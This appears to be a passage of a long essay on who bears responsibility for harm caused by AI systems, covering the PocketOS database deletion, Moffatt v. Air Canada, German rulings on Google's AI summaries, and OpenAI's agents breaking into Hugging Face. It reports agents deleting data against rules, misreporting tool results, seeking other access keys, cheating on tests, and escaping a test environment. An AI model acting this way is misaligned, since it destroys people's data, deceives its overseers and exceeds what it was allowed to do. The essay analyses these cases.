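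Anthropic had documented a related problem with this model, Claude Opus 4.6, in its system card, the safety report released with the model in February 2026. In one test, a software tool returned the wrong answer to a sum, 492 instead of 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic traced the mistake to an answer the model had worked out before it used the tool. If the model can misreport a number it has just been given, its explanation of its own motives deserves even less trust.

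In its confession, the agent also quotes a blunt order never to guess, which it admits it broke, and a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. The git rule does not literally cover the agent's command, which went to a cloud provider. Reading the rule more broadly was reasonable, and Crane said that his project's configuration contained explicit safety rules, but the quoted rules do not explicitly forbid deleting a storage volume.

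Some of the confession can be checked. Railway published the same deletion command that Crane did, and nobody claims that a person asked for the deletion. The agent's stated reason, that it believed the volume belonged to the test copy, remains unsupported. Futurism noted that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself. The full record of what the agent read and wrote before it acted, together with Railway's logs, would be better evidence. Investigators could also rebuild the environment and run the same model in it many times, which they can never do with a human employee.

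### Applying the tests to PocketOS

Just culture judges people's acts one by one. The first person to consider is whoever created the key and left it in a file. Crane says the company did not know how much the key could do. If so, creating a key with such broad scope was a human error. Leaving it in a readable file is better described as at-risk behaviour, a convenient habit whose danger was not apparent. The substitution test favours this person, because Railway admits that its own process led customers towards the broadest key. The right response is to coach the person, replace the key and change the process.

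The person supervising the agent is harder to judge without knowing the approval setting. If that person had turned approvals off knowing that the agent could reach production data, the choice would be close to recklessness. But Crane says he thought the agent was working in a test copy and that he did not know what the key allowed. If approvals were on and the person clicked through, most colleagues would probably have done the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement promoting its automated alternative, reports that 1,053 paid testers caught a clearly dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time.

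Railway's staff need examining too. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API command and lost a production database. In *Postgress volume lost*, a request on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether anything could be recovered. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as documented, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer did not say whether an AI was involved. But the exchange shows that the command was dangerous no matter who used it, and that at least one Railway employee had seen the result.

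That employee answered accurately and probably had no power to change the API, so blaming them would make no sense. Whether someone senior knowingly left the gap open is a separate question, and Railway has published nothing about it. Eleven days is a short time to redesign a command that customers' automated scripts depend on, and Cooper said the improvements were already under way.

Marx's responses do not fit the agent, since there is nobody to console or discipline. The substitution test fits well, because Anthropic can put one model in another's place and count the results. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports that the model was more cautious than its predecessor in more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some involving the deletion of data volumes. But in tests where it operated a computer's graphical interface and the task was impossible, it more often invented workarounds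 without permission, even when its instructions discouraged them. PocketOS's agent was doing coding work, as in the first set of tests, but it met an obstacle, as in the second.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal incident in which an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other keys. A different agent in Crane's setup might have stopped to ask. The tests give no rate for this exact situation, and no party has published a replay of it.

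### Whether punishment suppresses reporting

Railway could repair its API because it learned what had happened. Supporters of just culture say that people who expect punishment hide their mistakes, which keeps this kind of information from coming out. The evidence comes mostly from aviation and medicine.

In 2001 Denmark's parliament passed a law protecting aviation staff from punishment for incidents they report within 72 hours. The law keeps reports confidential, but it does not protect anyone who was involved in an accident, committed sabotage or was negligent through drink or drugs. Controllers at Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, filed about 15 reports in the year before the system began and about 980 in its first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from an international aviation group called the Global Aviation Information Network.

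The jump is too large to be chance, but the law changed several things at once. It also made failure to report a punishable offence, and the new system invited reports of minor events that nobody had previously counted. Losses of separation, when two aircraft come too close, give a better comparison because they were reportable both before and after the law. Those reports still rose roughly threefold, from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Without a comparison country, it is impossible to tell how much immunity, confidentiality and compulsion each contributed.

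The European Union later built similar protection into Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. It defines just culture as one in which staff are not punished for acts "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Employers may not use a report against the person who made it, except in serious cases such as wilful misconduct. Each organisation must also consult staff representatives and then write down how it will apply these principles, which partly answers Dekker's question about who draws the line. National criminal law still applies. The regulation provides only weak evidence about reporting, because it took effect across the EU at once and left no comparison group. Its adoption shows that legislators found the argument persuasive enough to make just culture binding on a whole industry.

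Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust in north-west England that mainly provided mental health care, tried a different version from 2016. After an incident, its managers ask who has been hurt, what they need and whose job it is to meet that need before asking which rule somebody broke. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, compared the trust before and after the change and found fewer suspensions and dismissals, more reports of adverse events and less sickness absence. They estimated the economic benefit at about £2.5 million, roughly 1 per cent of the trust's total costs.

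The result is promising, but the study has a weak design. It covers one trust, which took over other health services during the same years, and has no comparison group. Dekker's co-authors included the trust's chief executive and its workforce director, so the people who introduced the policy helped to evaluate it.

More reports could also mean more mistakes. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of eight hospital units, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson found more recorded medication errors in units with better-rated leadership. She concluded that nurses there were more willing to admit them. Her sample was small, but the finding supports reading the rise in reports in Denmark and at Mersey Care as greater openness.

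Supporters of just culture often cite the case of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In December 2017 she gave a patient, Charlene Murphey, a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and Murphey died. Vaught had overridden a safeguard on the medicine cabinet and missed several warnings. She reported the mistake as soon as she realised it. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

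The American Nurses Association and other professional bodies warned that the verdict would lead nurses to hide their errors, and some nurses said publicly that they were leaving the profession. In 2024 Kentucky passed a law shielding health workers from criminal charges over most unintentional mistakes. These reactions show that professionals feared the verdict, but the warning about hidden errors was a prediction. A test would compare error reports in Tennessee and elsewhere before and after March 2022, with some allowance for the pandemic's disruption of hospitals.

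The case is also an imperfect example of honesty punished, because Vaught's own report to the hospital did not set off the prosecution. Vanderbilt dismissed her and settled with the patient's family, but did not report the error to regulators as it should have, and they learned of it from an anonymous tip. Many nurses thought that the hospital's silence and its habit of allowing overrides deserved as much scrutiny as Vaught did. Prosecutors thought that missing so many warnings amounted to gross neglect. Both sides could have used Marx's table and still disagreed about which row her conduct belonged in.

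There is fairly good evidence that protection increases reporting, but poor evidence of how much. The studies concern people who report their own mistakes to an employer or regulator. They do not address whether companies that build and run AI agents respond in the same way.

### Repeat offenders

Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two leaders of the American patient-safety movement, warned in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009) that their colleagues had taken the systems view too far. Their main example was hand-washing. Many doctors still did not clean their hands after hospitals had trained staff and put dispensers by the beds, and Wachter and Pronovost argued that the system was no longer the problem. They proposed penalties, such as a week's suspension from patient care, for doctors who persisted after a warning. They would apply penalties only if the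 hazard was serious, the rule demonstrably reduced it, staff knew the rule, and the hospital had already made it easy to follow.

Wachter and Pronovost's objection is strong against "no blame" but weaker against just culture, which has always included discipline. Reason's sequence includes a check for a history of unsafe acts, and a person who keeps taking a shortcut after coaching can no longer claim not to have seen the risk. The objection is really to how organisations apply just culture, since a manager who dislikes confrontation can easily label everything a system problem.

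Their conditions apply well to AI agents. Before a company punishes engineers for approving bad commands, it should check that it gave the agent an access key with narrow permissions and showed the engineers few enough approval prompts that they could read each one. PocketOS would not have met the first of these two conditions.

The same reasoning applies to firms with a history of similar incidents. Crane listed earlier cases in which Cursor's agent had reportedly ignored instructions, including one in December 2025 that a Cursor team member attributed to a "critical bug". If his list is accurate, Cursor had received the equivalent of several warnings.

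### Whether companies deserve the same protection

Just culture developed to protect employees, who work under conditions they did not choose and can lose their livelihoods. A company largely chooses its own conditions. If it answers an accusation by talking about latent failures and complex systems, it can spread responsibility so widely that nobody owes anything. This would be the opposite of the moral crumple zone, because the organisation would escape blame instead of the machine.

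Regulators have tried extending the protection to companies. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs a programme that waives fines for airlines that promptly disclose their own unintentional violations, stop them and fix the cause. In 2007 Southwest Airlines used it to disclose that it had missed required inspections for cracks on dozens of aircraft. It then kept flying passengers in them for several days, which an FAA supervisor allowed. After two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, the agency proposed a $10.2 million penalty, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. The programme survived, but the case shows that protection for companies works only if the regulator is willing to withdraw it.

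The substitution test works poorly for companies. Applied to Railway, the test would be whether a similar cloud provider would have left an instant delete command in its API. An employee would pass if many peers would have done the same, but American courts have not accepted that defense from companies since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In that case, two tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but the court held these owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. An individual engineer usually cannot change industry practice, while a company can at least change its own product.

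Another objection is that just culture does not compensate the people harmed. PocketOS got its data back, but the rental companies had already lost a Saturday's work, and neither Crane's post nor Railway's account mentions any payment to them. Supporters reply that just culture was never meant to decide who pays, and that disciplining someone would not have compensated the rental companies either. Just culture can also operate alongside a compensation scheme. Danish hospitals protect staff who report errors, while a separate scheme compensates injured patients without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault.

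The reply is convincing only where such a scheme exists. Without one, victims depend on lawsuits, and a company that expects a lawsuit has reason to keep its internal review private. It could therefore be reasonable to protect companies from regulatory fines for what they disclose, but not from claims by the people they harmed. Some AI developers already publish reports on their own agents' misbehaviour without this protection, though they choose what to include.

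Railway also published its account without needing a promise of immunity, but only after Crane's post had drawn millions of views. The customer who lost a database on 13 April had no viral post and received a quotation from the documentation. Railway did not change the command until after the PocketOS incident.

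## The case for holding the deploying organisation responsible

Those who would hold the deployer responsible start by asking who should compensate the people harmed, which just culture does not decide. The customers of a business that runs an AI system, like the car rental companies that relied on PocketOS, usually deal only with that business and may never learn who made the model. The business chose the system, set its permissions and profits from its work. Supporters of this view conclude that the business should be responsible for the system's mistakes, as an employer is for those of its staff.

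In 2012, in a case about abuse at a Catholic residential school, the UK Supreme Court set out why employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit. An employer is more likely than the employee to have money or insurance. The employee acts on the employer's behalf and as part of its business. The employer created the risk by giving the employee the job, and it has some control over the work. Most of these reasons apply equally to an airline that replaces a call-centre worker with a chatbot. A customer loses the same money whether the worker or the chatbot gives the wrong answer, and it would be odd if replacing the worker reduced the airline's liability as well as its wage bill.

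The comparison between deployers and employers is weakest on control. An employer can explain a mistake to a clerk and expect the clerk to remember, while a deployer can restrict a chatbot but cannot be sure that it will follow an instruction. The comparison also does not hold in English law, which has no vicarious liability for AI systems.

English law comes closest to holding deployers liable without fault through non-delegable duties, which an organisation keeps even when somebody else does the work. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's account of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, gives the example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps, and it would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Hospitals owe this kind of duty to patients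 and employers owe it to staff, but shops do not generally owe it to customers.

The view matters when a chatbot or agent gives a false account on a business's behalf, and helps little in a fraud like Arup's.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the view its main theoretical support in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people normally hold the maker or user of a machine responsible for what it does because that person can know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither of them could have predicted, so it would be unfair to blame them for that behaviour. Society could give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover some of the harm.

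Suppose a developer trains a model carefully and a shop tests a chatbot built on it with a thousand questions. The chatbot then invents a refund rule, and a customer who has no reason to doubt it loses £300. Nobody was careless, so a claim in negligence fails and the customer bears the loss.

A common reply is that the responsibility gap is smaller than Matthias thought, because somebody always decides to use an unpredictable machine. If a shop knew that chatbots sometimes invent rules and still let one answer questions about refunds, it may have been careless even though it could not have predicted the particular error. This reply works in many cases, but it does not cover a deployer that weighed the risk sensibly and was unlucky.

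For those cases, supporters of organisational liability would make the deployer pay without asking who was at fault. They argue that the shop gains from the thousand correct answers, so it should also bear the cost of the wrong one. This settles who pays, but there may still be nobody who deserves blame, which some people will find unsatisfying. John Danaher, another philosopher, warned in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people who want somebody to punish may pick a scapegoat, a worry much like Elish's about moral crumple zones.

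### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a well-known case about a chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare, and should "kindly do so within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

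The words "bereavement fares" in this reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that passengers could not claim after travelling. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid C$1,630.36 for two one-way flights between Vancouver and Toronto, and applied for the refund within a week of the death. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and promised to have it updated, but the airline still would not pay.

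Air Canada argued in its defence that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. It also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, and relied on its conditions of carriage.

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the first argument "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, when it was just part of the airline's website. The phrase "separate legal entity" is his summary, though many retellings attribute it to Air Canada. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill discussed below, quotes one of these retellings, a BBC article.

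Rivers rejected the second argument because Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one part against the other. The third failed because Air Canada described its contract terms without producing them.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation, meaning it had failed to take reasonable care to give accurate information to a customer who reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

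The result in Moffatt v. Air Canada is surely right, but the reasoning settles less than the case's fame suggests. The tribunal applied negligence, not strict liability, so an airline that proved it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win. Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked. An airline that produced its contract terms might also do better. No lawyer argued the case for either side, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts.

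The chatbot was also probably unlike today's. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its reply reads like text an employee had written in advance. If so, a person at Air Canada made the mistake, and the case did not involve Matthias's gap.

### Google's AI search summaries

A German case involved text that no person had written. In January 2026, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam" when people typed in the name of a Munich publishing business. Those who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes from several web pages. It stated that the business was known for dubious practices, described how the supposed scam worked and advised readers what to do about it. The AI had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. One source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

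The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints at that email address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search eight days after the first complaint still produced a similar summary. By the time of the judgment the summaries had changed, and some now included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

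On 28 May the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims in its AI overview, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German law had long protected search engines from liability for other people's web pages until somebody notified them of an obvious violation. The court decided that this protection did not apply because the overview was Google's own statement, with its own wording and structure and with claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google was responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the algorithms.

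The court also reasoned that Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting anyone, but could not check the truth of a stranger's website that way. It added that if Google were not liable, the publishers might have nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the false claims.

Google argued that sensible users can see from the links that a summary rests on other people's pages and know not to trust AI text blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but rejected the defence. Readers' ability to disprove a statement with further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper front pages, since many people read the headline and never open the paper. An AI Overview is likewise complete in itself, and this one contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to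 check it. The court added that the summary would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

That last point applies to almost any assistant that a business offers to save people time. The defence also suits this case badly because the publishers could not protect themselves by checking, though the court did not need to give this reason. The damage came from other people who did not check. Moffatt, by contrast, had a link he could have followed. The lawyers who filed invented cases are different again, because they had accepted a professional duty to check.

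Google also said that this kind of liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. The court replied that people could search the web well from the links alone.

The ruling is an interim order, and Google plans to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). It awards no damages. Under German law, damages generally require fault, but an order to stop does not. The court did not decide whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. Nor did it say what would happen if every summary carried a clear warning.

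Google is also both the deployer and the developer of this system. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) argued that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system says. This goes further than the court did. The argument from control over the algorithms fits Google well, but it applies poorly to a shop that rents someone else's model.

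German courts do not all agree. Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's complaint about AI-generated search content on imitation scents. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin court thought users understand that the summaries are drawn from other websites and that the search engine only provides the technical framework. Grünecker, a law firm, prefers this approach, partly because it fears stricter liability would lead to overly restrictive moderation.

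The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. The perfume company relied on trademark and competition law, so the Berlin court had to decide whether the text was the search engine's own commercial communication, while the Munich court considered a false accusation. Vetrugno lists three more rulings, from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, that recognise some liability for AI output. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the question nationally.

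### Laws and guidance against blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A committee of the legislature knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried it.

TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the aim but feared that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. In September 2025 the state senate amended the bill to clarify the point. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

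AB 316 is quite narrow. A shop whose chatbot invented a refund rule can no longer argue that the chatbot acted on its own. But it can still argue that it tested the chatbot properly and that nobody could have foreseen the error, and a jury may find it hard to tell these arguments apart. The claimant still has to prove the whole case, as the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged. The law therefore stops defendants from exploiting the responsibility gap by blaming the machine, but it does not make a careful defendant pay damages. It also covers both deployers and developers without settling which of them should be held responsible.

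The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's non-binding statement covers harm that nobody intended. When an AI system acts autonomously, the Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explained that the reasoning rests on a comparison with children. An adult who carelessly gives a child the chance to cause damage usually cannot escape liability by pointing out that the child acted deliberately.

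The exception for unforeseeable acts could be broad or narrow. English law has not usually required a defendant to foresee exactly how an accident would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), an appeal from Scotland, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole that workers had left unattended, and an explosion burned him badly. The workers' employer was liable because burns from the lamp were foreseeable, although an explosion was not. A court that takes the same approach to AI might ask only whether a false answer about refunds was foreseeable, which it now plainly is.

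Publicity also makes other kinds of misbehaviour foreseeable. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* presents the statement alongside OpenAI's reported disclosure, at about the same time, that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. After such incidents, a company that gives an agent broad access will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the agent to exceed its instructions.

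The Taskforce expects courts to treat a chatbot's false statement as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. Moffatt would probably win on this approach. Courts are less likely to treat a business as the speaker if it clearly labels the text as AI-generated and warns that nobody has reviewed it. This is reasonable for a general-purpose assistant, but less so for an airline that invites customers to ask its chatbot about fares, because the warning contradicts the invitation.

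For defamation, the Taskforce would ask whether a company took part in or authorised the publication. According to another firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a company is more likely to have done so if it deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business. An English court might therefore reach the same result as the Munich court, but by different reasoning.

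The Taskforce also addresses the problem that only the deployer or developer may have records of what the system did. If a company failed to keep records it should have kept, a court may interpret the claimant's evidence generously. This would give deployers a reason to log what their systems do. A claimant who ignores an obvious danger can lose part of the damages. Mishcon de Reya gives the example of a driver who follows an AI system's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists.

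In the Taskforce's view, the victim of Matthias's careful but unlucky deployer would usually bear the loss. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce thinks companies that develop or use AI are generally not liable to people with whom they have no contract, unless they were negligent or deliberately at fault. The main exceptions are non-delegable duties and injuries or damage from AI built into physical products. Customers are better protected because a business that breaks a contract usually has to pay even if it was careful. In England, the responsibility gap therefore matters most for people who have no contract with the company, such as the Munich publishers.

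### Whether small deployers can bear the responsibility

Most deployers are much smaller than Google or Air Canada. A dental practice that rents a chatbot to answer patients' questions cannot inspect or repair the model behind it.

Supporters of deployer liability reply that employers cannot inspect their employees' minds either. The practice still decides what the chatbot may talk about, whether it can book or cancel appointments, and whether a receptionist reads its messages before they go out. It can also stop the chatbot from quoting prices. This reply holds for the practice's own choices, but not for faults that no deployer's testing would reveal, such as a rare misreading of dates that appears only after the supplier updates the model. Thousands of practices might then give patients the wrong day on the same morning, and only the supplier could see the pattern.

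A small deployer may also be unable to pay. The Supreme Court's first reason for making employers liable was that they usually have money or insurance, and a small company whose agent destroys a large client's records may have neither. British law requires most employers to insure against claims by injured staff, but no rule requires businesses to insure against what their AI systems do. Compulsory insurance would help victims, though insurers would need a record of past losses to set premiums, and there is only a short record for agents.

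Until then, a victim whose deployer is insolvent needs somebody else to sue. English law lets a claimant recover the whole loss from any defendant who is liable for it, so the victim does not have to work out each defendant's share. But this only helps if another defendant is liable, and the Taskforce thinks that the developer of a general-purpose model often will not be. The objection is therefore a good reason to hold other parties responsible as well, but not to excuse a deployer that can pay.

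The third difficulty is the contract between the deployer and its supplier. A business that buys an AI tool on standard terms may remain fully liable to its own customers while the supplier accepts little or no liability. A&O Shearman calls this position the "squeezed middle". Defenders of the deployer's liability answer that the patient never agreed to the supplier's terms and should not lose money because of them, and that the deployer could have bought another tool or kept its receptionist.

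This argument is convincing on the patient's behalf, but the deployer's choice may mean little if every supplier offers similar terms. Holding the deployer responsible also lets a developer pass the cost of its own mistakes on to customers who cannot correct them.

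## The case for holding the model developer responsible

If a supplier's update makes thousands of dental chatbots misread dates on the same morning, only the company that trained the model can repair it. That company also hears about failures from all its customers and can spread the loss. A developer with 50 million subscribers can recover a £1 million claim by charging each of them two pence, while the same claim might close a dental practice. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though she would leave a share of it to companies that host and deploy the models.

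The argument is weaker for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot see how people use the copies and cannot correct or withdraw them.

Responsibility also depends on what went wrong. A model may do something harmful that nobody asked for. It may work as designed and give a criminal exactly what he asked for. Or a deployer may give a sound model too much access or the wrong instructions. The developer's responsibility is clearest in the first case, and the best-documented example happened in July 2026.

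### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI system acting on its own had broken into its servers. It did not know whose model was behind the attack. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The company had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack, and the models had broken into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

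OpenAI had trained the models, set the conditions of the test and run it, so it was developer, deployer and operator at once. No customer had misconfigured anything, and no criminal had given orders. OpenAI mentioned flaws in other companies' software but did not blame those companies. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report it released on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that "this incident should never have occurred".

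The summary first attributed the incident to the models' behaviour. The models had a habit of cheating on tasks, which one training run had reinforced. They rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents also adopted goals from other agents without much suspicion. Some wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part.

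OpenAI also blamed its own safeguards, because it had not applied the protections on its public products to this test. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. OpenAI also said its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. The hundredfold drop complicates the argument that only the developer can make a model safe. Much of the improvement came from the instructions and software around the model, and a deployer controls some of those, although OpenAI controlled all of them in this case.

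The last cause was slow escalation. A team inside OpenAI had noticed some of the agents' forbidden activity in late May, but the people leading the response to a related security incident in early July did not grasp what it meant. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary it published the same day says "should have", which would be more useful to a lawyer arguing against the company.

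OpenAI asked two outside groups to examine the models' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the groups examined only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and the week in which OpenAI discovered the attack, so the public account of what OpenAI missed comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

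Hugging Face was conciliatory. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in the announcement of 21 July. Four days later he wrote that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked them for "radical transparency" about the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. The agents had gained access to five customer datasets on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI's assurance that the events did not affect customer data refers only to its own customers. OpenAI does not mention any payment to Hugging Face's customers in its two public accounts.

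State officials were harsher. In early August, 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (MLex, 2026). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and take away any profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but it had told the public about only 27.

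Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He has a point about fairness, because Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after the attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. But his reply may hurt OpenAI legally, because California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and a danger that the whole industry has identified is easier to foresee. Much depends on how broadly the court describes the danger. OpenAI acknowledges in its own summary that AI systems have cheated on tasks for at least a decade, but few people had expected one to cheat by attacking another company for two and a half days.

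The lawsuit would do little for the victims. California can ask for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every person whom a misleading statement reached, the total could be enormous. Either way, the money would go to public funds, not to the people whose datasets the agents opened.

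### What a victim can claim when a model misbehaves

The victim of a computer break-in would normally turn to hacking law, but that law fits badly here. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a US Senate subcommittee in the week of OpenAI's pledges at the White House that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* explained that the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. OpenAI intended its models to attack targets inside a test, but as far as anyone knows, nobody at the company intended them to attack Hugging Face. One agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", but an agent is not a person under the statute, and its reasoning does not show what any employee intended.

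Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that an agent might do something for which the state would prosecute a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is too strong if applied to every kind of claim, because negligence does not require intent. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI carelessly ran a dangerous test, and OpenAI's own report would supply much of the evidence. However, many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the cost of investigating a break-in may count as one.

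Individuals in the European Union will soon have a better claim. The revised Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability for defective products, applies to those that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It changes the older rules in several ways that matter for AI:

- Courts may take a product's ability to keep learning into account when they decide whether it was as safe as people were entitled to expect.
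- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.
- The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, which could reach the developer of a model inside somebody else's chatbot.

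The company cannot use a contract to exclude this liability to the injured person. It also cannot reduce its liability by showing that an outsider, such as a hacker who exploited the defect, contributed to the harm.

But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that the victim does not use solely for professional purposes. It would not compensate a customer who loses £300 because a chatbot invented a refund rule, or a business like PocketOS that lost its production database. Many member states also let a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence should be hard to use when a model invents facts, since every developer knows that models do this, and easier to use for behaviour that nobody has seen before.

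In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion law that would have helped with some of these gaps. It kept the requirement of fault, but in some cases courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. It would also have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Claims for purely financial loss therefore remain governed by the national laws of the 27 member states, which differ considerably on whether a careless party must compensate for such loss.

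American courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product. The closest they have come is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbot characters on the Character.AI app, some of which presented themselves as real people. She sued the company, its founders and Google, which had links to the technology. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and let a claim go forward against Google as the maker of a component.

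The ruling was a large step for claimants, but in refusing to dismiss the claim, the judge decided only that it could succeed if the alleged facts were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the design was defective. It is also hard to separate design from ideas in a system whose design is visible only in what it writes. Florida's attorney general may force a court to make that distinction. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state sued in June on ten counts, including negligence and strict liability.

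### When a criminal uses the tool

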